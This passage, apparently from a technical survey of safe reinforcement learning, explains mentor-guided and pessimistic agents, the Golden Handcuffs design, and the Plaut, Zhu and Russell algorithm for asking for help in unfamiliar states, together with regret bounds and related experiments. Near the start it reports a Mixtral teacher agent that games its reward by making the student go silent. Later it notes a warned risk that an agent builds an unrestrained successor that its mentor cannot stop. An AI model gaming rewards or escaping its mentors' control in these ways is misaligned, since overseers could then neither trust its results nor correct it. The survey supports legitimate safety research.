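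An experiment with the language model Mixtral showed a milder version of the problem. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied cheerfully. Its total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) per conversation. It used most of this allowance to switch to saying nothing, because the student's empty replies earned a safe, middling reward. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

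The proposed repair measures divergence from the cautious imitator that takes the lowest probability for each action. Since its probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, an agent that stays within a given limit of the imitator also stays within that limit of the demonstrator, and so never does anything the demonstrator would never do. This guarantee covers the actions the agent takes in pursuit of reward, which Mentee's does not.

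The protection is weaker against things the demonstrator would very rarely do. With a limit of 10 nats, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator could have about a 52% chance under the agent. The agent must also be free to ask for help instead of acting, because there may be no policy within the limit. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to approximate the cautious imitator, so their experiment shows the problem but doesn't test their solution.

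### Making unprecedented actions look costly

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to an agent that maximises reward in general environments and uses a device much like the −30 in Mentee's grid. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also covers environments where the reward can fall to $-L$, for some large $L$. The agent follows its reward-maximising policy unless its best expected value is −1 or less, in which case a mentor takes over. It also hands control to a mentor at random, with a probability that falls over time as $t^{-1/3}$, so that it keeps learning from what its mentors do.

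Suppose a decidable event $E$ has never happened, and that an environment where $E$ brings a reward of $-L$ forever has a probability of $p$ given the history. If the agent causes $E$, its expected value is at most

$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times L = 1 - (L+1)\,p.$$

This is −1 or less when $L + 1 \geq 2/p$. If describing $E$ takes 20 bits, $p$ is about one in a million and $L$ has to be about 2.1 million, ignoring a constant that depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. The agent then takes a better option if it has one, and otherwise hands over to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the reward-maximising policy is never the first to cause an event that simple.

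Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a similar guarantee, but only with high probability, and there is no bound on how long it takes to catch up with its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has sublinear regret against the best of its mentors, meaning that its average shortfall in future value goes to zero at a known rate. If its mentors never enter a trap that a short program can recognise, the agent doesn't either. This closes the gap in Mentee's guarantee for simple traps, but not for traps that only a long program can recognise.

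The constants are again large. With $L$ at 2.1 million, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound allows about 15 billion steps on which the agent defers for safety. The bound on random handovers allows them on about half of the first billion steps and 7% of the first trillion.

The agent is also uncomputable. It doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so a large enough $L$ also rules out $E$ when $E$ is a simple achievement beyond the mentors' abilities. The safety guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the bad event, even when they take over partway through something the agent began. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks these restraints and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

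Their regret bound still starts from the agent's own history, and one that starts from the beginning needs further assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe.

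## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell use a simple model of irreversible harm to show why an agent that asks too rarely can fail even with a perfect mentor. At each step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. If no catastrophe has happened yet, an action $a$ avoids one at that step with probability $\mu_t(s_t,a)$. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over $T$ steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in real life people find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

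In their example, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions. They divide the range into many equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. The mentor always knows the safe action, but an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others. If the sections far outnumber the agent's questions, it has to guess in most of them, and about half its guesses are wrong. With a million steps, 100,000 sections and 10,000 questions, the average wrong action might have a risk of only 1 in 400,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in three. With 1,000 questions and a suitable number of sections, the chance is about 2%.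 If the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero as $T$ grows, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in the worst such example also goes to zero.

The agent fails because the mentor's policy is a long list of coin tosses, which no agent could learn without asking about nearly every section. To get a positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and that the mentor's answer in one state is a good guide to similar states. They show that neither assumption is enough by itself.

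### One life among infinitely many states

Plaut and colleagues extend this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent acts without resets in a multichain MDP, which may contain traps. The number of states can be infinite, whereas Kosoy assumed it was finite, as did Maillard and colleagues. Each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space. For example, a car's state might consist of its position, its speed and the distance to the car in front.

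The agent starts with no data and learns only from the mentor's answers, ignoring any rewards it receives. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which may be far from optimal. Plaut and colleagues want the number of questions to be sublinear in $T$, so that the agent gradually needs less help. They also want sublinear regret, measured against a mentor who starts in the same state and acts alone.

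### Local generalization

The assumption about similar states is called local generalization. In the catastrophe model, it requires a constant $L$ such that for all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \leq L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

The first term on the left is the safety, in state $s$, of the action the mentor would take there. The second is the safety, also in $s$, of the action the mentor would take in $s'$. For example, if a radiologist says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can be ignored, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

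If the mentor would take the same action in both states, the left side is zero and the condition holds. The condition therefore matters only where the mentor's action changes. Suppose a mentor walks towards a cliff in steps equally likely to be any length from 40 to 60 cm, and stops once it is less than 60 cm from the edge. An agent 59 cm from the edge that takes another step, as the mentor did at 61 cm, has a 5% chance of falling. The risk rises by 5 percentage points for each centimetre closer to the edge, so the condition holds with $L = 0.05$ per centimetre. If every step were exactly 50 cm long, the risk would jump from 0 to 100% at 50 cm from the edge, and no value of $L$ would work.

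Describing the state differently can sometimes help. If the danger rose abruptly above 3 mm, a good description would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, because they would not be similar cases. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or how the description works, but it must be able to measure the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant state in its records.

For MDPs, Plaut and colleagues apply the condition to what happens next:

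$$\left\| P(s,\pi^m(s)) - P(s,\pi^m(s')) \right\|_{TV} \leq L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two actions give to the same set of next states. This is a much stronger requirement, because it applies even when both actions are harmless. If a driver would pass an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from another position a centimetre away, and the two manoeuvres lead to different places, then $L$ must be at least 100 per metre. When the result of every action is certain, a mentor cannot choose actions with different results in two states less than $1/L$ apart.

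### The algorithm

The agent combines a default learner, which tries to predict what the mentor would do, with a check for unfamiliar states. It also keeps a list of the states that were unfamiliar when it reached them, with the mentor's action in each. At each step:

1. The default learner proposes an action $\tilde a$.
2. The agent looks through its list for states in which the mentor took $\tilde a$. If none of them is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current state, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds the state to its list.
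3. Otherwise it takes $\tilde a$.
4. With probability $k/T$, whether or not the state was familiar, the default learner also learns from the mentor's answer. If the agent has not already asked on this step, it does so now.

Suppose a radiologist has told the agent to ignore a 3 mm spot and to order a biopsy of an 8 mm spot, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 mm.

| New spot | Proposal | Nearest spot with the same answer | Result |
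|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 mm | ignore | 3 mm | the agent ignores it |
| 3.1 mm | biopsy | 8 mm | the agent asks |
| 5 mm | ignore | 3 mm | the agent asks |
| 7.8 mm | biopsy | 8 mm | the agent orders a biopsy |

The second row shows why the check includes the proposed action. The spot is familiar, but the radiologist has never ordered a biopsy of anything like it. The agent acts alone only if the mentor has taken the same action in a state within $\varepsilon$. By local generalization, its action is then at most $L\varepsilon$ riskier than the mentor's, even if the proposal is wrong.

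The list starts empty, so the agent always asks for help on its first step. In Heaven or Hell it therefore copies the mentor, whereas Mentee could act on a misleading prior before ever deferring to the mentor.

On a familiar step, the agent takes the proposed action even if it has just asked the mentor and received a different answer. The proofs allow this because the extra risk is small, but a designer could have the agent copy the mentor on these steps too without weakening the guarantee.

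### From constant feedback to occasional questions

Plaut and colleagues prove their result by three reductions that each turn a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The easiest problem is standard online learning, in which a learner predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the right answer. A wrong prediction adds at most 1 to the learner's loss and has no lasting effect, so catastrophe is impossible.

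The learner knows a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and the number of mistakes it makes depends on how rich that class is. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee not to exceed, whatever states it encounters. Even some very simple classes have no such limit, such as the rules of the form "brake if the car in front is closer than $x$ metres", where $x$ is unknown. An opponent can keep choosing a distance halfway between the longest at which the mentor is known to brake and the shortest at which it is known not to. Either answer is possible there, so the opponent can make every prediction wrong.

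This class does have a finite VC dimension, the largest number of states to which its policies can assign every combination of two actions. Here it is 1, because no policy in the class brakes at 20 metres but not at 10. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are partly random. This condition, called $\sigma$-smoothness, means that no set of states is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution. The number of mistakes over $T$ steps is then at most on the order of $d \log T + 1/\sigma$. Under this condition, the learner can give each candidate policy a weight, divide the weight by about 2.7 whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor, and propose each action with probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.

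The first reduction removes the need for feedback on every step. On each of the $T$ steps, the agent asks for help with probability $k/T$, and the learner learns only from the steps where the agent asks. Because these steps are chosen at random, each mistake on them corresponds to about $T/k$ mistakes over the whole run. If the learner would make at most $R$ mistakes in $k$ steps with full feedback, it makes at most about $RT/k$ mistakes over the whole run. With a million steps, about 32,000 random questions and $R = 1$, the bound is about 32 mistakes.

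### From few mistakes to little risk

The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states. It doesn't prevent the default learner from making mistakes, but it limits the extra risk from each one to $L\varepsilon$. The agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, is therefore at most

$$L\varepsilon \times \text{number of mistakes}.$$

With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the 32 mistakes add up to a risk of about 3.2%.

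The check also makes the agent ask more questions, which Plaut and colleagues count in two groups. In the first group, the proposal was wrong, so each question coincides with one of the 32 mistakes. In the second, the proposal was right, so the state must be more than $\varepsilon$ away from every earlier state in the group where the mentor took the same action. Otherwise the agent would have recognised it as familiar. If the states the agent encounters lie within a distance $D$ of each other in $n$ dimensions, only on the order of $(D/\varepsilon)^n$ of them can be that far apart for each action. With $D = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 1,000 in one dimension, but it grows exponentially with $n$.

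### Why the total risk must shrink

In standard online learning, a total loss of 1,000 over a million steps would be excellent, because the average loss is only 0.001 per step. But an agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of those steps has essentially no chance of avoiding one. Even if the per-step risks added up to just 1, however long the run, the agent would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total extra risk to go to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

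The total can't fall during a run, because the agent can't undo a risk it has already taken. It falls as a function of $T$ because the designer chooses $\varepsilon$ and $k$ based on the planned length of the run. An agent built for a longer run uses a stricter test of familiarity from its first step and asks more questions in total.

The designer must therefore know $T$ in advance. Both papers suggest avoiding this by restarting the algorithm with longer and longer runs, a standard method that Liaw and Plaut also mention for their abstaining agent. Restarting works for sublinear regret, but it doesn't make the total risk go to zero, because the risks from the earlier runs remain. With one-dimensional states, a first run of a million steps and each later run twice as long as the one before, the risks of all the runs add up to about 20%.

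### From little risk to high reward

The third reduction concerns reward and doesn't change the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of this kind also has low regret in MDPs.

The guarantee covers more than one kind of catastrophe, which matters because an agent that stood still forever might avoid every catastrophe in a particular MDP and still earn nothing. The agent never observes the probabilities $\mu_t$, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and the bound on its extra risk must hold for every definition that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose an arbitrary set of states $X$ for each step and define "no catastrophe" as landing in $X$. If the mentor would cross a bridge, $X$ could be the far bank, and standing still would then be a catastrophe.

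Because the bound holds for every choice of these sets, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states at any given step can fall below the mentor's by at most the total extra risk. The agent is therefore unlikely to reach states that the mentor would never have reached alone. This also eases a worry about Kosoy's design, that an advisor might have to take over in a situation the agent created, such as a half-built nuclear reactor.

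To turn this into a bound on regret, Plaut and colleagues ask what the mentor would earn in the agent's states. Write $s^m_t$ for the state the mentor would have reached at step $t$ alone, and $M(s)$ for the reward of the mentor's action in state $s$. Regret then splits into a state-based part, which comes first, and an action-based part:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[ M(s^m_t) - M(s_t) \right] \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[ M(s_t) - r(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

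State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor's, and action-based regret is the immediate loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's own states. For example, suppose the mentor stays on the ridge and earns 0.5 per step, while the agent descends into the valley at once. The descent earns 1, so the action-based regret for that step is −0.5. It stays at −0.5 because the mentor could do no better than the agent in the valley. But every later step adds 0.3 to the state-based regret, because the valley yields 0.3 less per step than the ridge. Over a hundred steps, the state-based regret is 29.7 and the total regret is 29.2, so measuring only action-based regret would make the agent's worst move look like a success.

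Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so action-based regret is at most the number of steps on which the agent acts differently from the mentor. State-based regret is at most $T$ times the total extra risk, because a single bad step at the start can reduce the reward on every later step. This is another reason the total risk must shrink, since the bound would grow in proportion to $T$ if the risk stayed constant. In the running example, action-based regret is at most about 32 and state-based regret is at most about 32,000.

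### What the bounds amount to

Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. In the case of finite VC dimension, the regret is then at most of the order of

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d \log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the expected number of questions at most of the order of

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right).$$

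When the Littlestone dimension is finite, the same bounds hold without the $1/\sigma$ terms, even if an opponent chooses the environment. Both bounds are sublinear, and Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

The table shows only the powers of $T$. The share in the last column is also the average regret per step and the total extra risk.

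| Dimensions $n$ | Steps $T$ | Familiarity threshold $\varepsilon$ | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.28 | 530,000 | 53% |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 0.08 | 285 billion | 28% |

In one dimension the agent becomes self-sufficient fairly quickly, but in ten dimensions it still needs help more than a quarter of the time after a trillion steps. Reducing that to 1% would take about $10^{44}$ steps. An agent that works from camera images must deal with thousands of dimensions unless someone finds a much more compact way to describe what it sees.

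The omitted factors make the guarantee even weaker. With $d = 1$ and $L = 1$, the factor $\log T$ multiplies the regret bound by about 14 at a million steps. Ignoring the remaining constants and $1/\sigma$, the one-dimensional bound is about 440,000, or 44% of the highest possible regret. The ten-dimensional bound is 7.4 million, which guarantees nothing because the regret can't exceed a million. The factor $D^n$ can weaken the bound on the number of questions just as seriously. It is 1,024 in ten dimensions if the states are spread over a distance of 2 instead of 1.

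This is partly due to the choice of $\varepsilon$ and $k$. The same theorems allow $\varepsilon = T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ and $k = T^{2n/(2n+1)}$, which lowers the exponent for both regret and questions to $2n/(2n+1)$. In one dimension, the agent would then need about 10,000 questions in a million steps, and its total extra risk would be about 1%. The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe* has the same risk but needs about 100,000 questions. In ten dimensions, these values would only reduce the number of questions from about 530,000 to 520,000.

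The dependence on dimension also appears when the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues note that in 2012 Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent, $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, for MDPs of this kind with infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of the mentor's past decisions at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking for help.

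### Matching the mentor instead of the best policy

Regret includes the loss from falling into a trap, so in that respect it is a stricter standard than asymptotic optimality. Yet the destruction theorem does not apply to this agent.

First, the agent only has to do nearly as well as its mentor, so it never has to try an action that the mentor avoids. The asymptotically optimal agent had to keep pressing a button because the next press might lead to paradise. If the mentor never presses the button, an agent that never presses it has no regret, even if pressing it would have led to paradise.

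Second, the guarantee doesn't cover every computable environment. The proof of the destruction theorem relies on an environment that behaves normally until the $n$th press and then changes completely. In an MDP, pressing a button in a given state always has the same probability of each outcome, unless the state includes a count of the presses.

Unlike Mentee's guarantee, a sublinear bound on regret measured from a common starting state also protects the agent against early mistakes. If the agent had a fixed 5% chance of going to Hell when its mentor would go to Heaven, its expected regret would be $0.05(T-1)$, which is linear in $T$. Under a sublinear bound, the probability of this mistake must therefore approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

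The agent is only as safe as its mentor. If the mentor enters Hell, an agent that follows has no regret relative to the mentor. The agent also copies the mentor's harmless faults, such as wasting time, which it can't detect because, unlike Kosoy's agent, it ignores rewards.

### Recognising an unfamiliar state

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. In the VC case, the default learner replaces the class of candidate policies with a finite sample that approximates it closely, and it has to update the weight of each policy in the sample separately. The sample can contain up to $(41T)^d$ policies, which is 41 million for $d = 1$ and a million steps, and about $10^{76}$ for $d = 10$ and the same number of steps. The designer must also know a class that contains the mentor's policy, and the agent must observe the whole state.

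The most serious requirement is that the agent measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Neither of the two theory papers includes experiments, but Plaut also worked on two experimental studies of how well existing detectors identify when an agent should ask for help.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels like the test levels. Trinh and colleagues tried several rules for when the agent should ask the mentor for help,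 using 1,000 levels for each experiment.

Five of the rules had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take. All five worked better than no help, but the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. If missing the coin had been a catastrophe, the agent would have asked too late to prevent it. Trinh and colleagues also tried a program that detects unusual inputs, applied either to the screen image or to the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better than the uncertainty rules, but no better than asking equally often at random times.

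Much better rules exist. When Trinh and colleagues trained a rule on the test levels, which a real designer could not do, it outperformed every other method and even the mentor playing alone. A version given the screen as input asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably didn't include the coin, because the agent could succeed in training by running to the right.

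Local generalization fails when two situations call for different actions but look identical in the agent's representation. The distance between them is then zero, so no value of $L$ can satisfy the condition, even if the agent measures distance in that representation perfectly.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent could hand control to an expert and later take it back. It had mastered its training tasks, but the test used different tasks and was its first time working with the expert. Each step under the expert's control reduced the agent's score, and the researchers varied the size of this penalty.

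To choose between versions of a method before the test, Danesh and colleagues simulated the test by training a deliberately weaker agent on only a few of the training tasks and letting the original agent play the expert. This helped them choose, but no method was consistently the best, and all of them did substantially worse than the best rule the researchers could find with access to the test. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the simplicity of the rules that the methods considered.

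The agents' rules for asking stayed fixed throughout, so these experiments do not test Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. An agent that added each answer to its list might at least avoid repeating a mistake, if it could recognise the situation. But the results show that current agents often cannot recognise an unfamiliar situation in time.

The theory has developed faster. In their conference slides for *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell listed three next steps: earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe, managing without a mentor, and applying the ideas to reinforcement learning and language models. An early version of the work on reward appeared in February 2025 as *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, and Plaut and colleagues published the final version in 2026. The claim in the early abstract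 was low regret "in any Markov Decision Process", and the final abstract adds the condition "under standard online learning assumptions". Liaw and Plaut's abstaining agent was a first answer to how an agent can manage without a mentor.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor could also learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal. Someone who recovers from serious food poisoning, for example, may be more careful about food afterwards. The researchers' current agent could not learn this way because it ignores everything except the mentor's answers.
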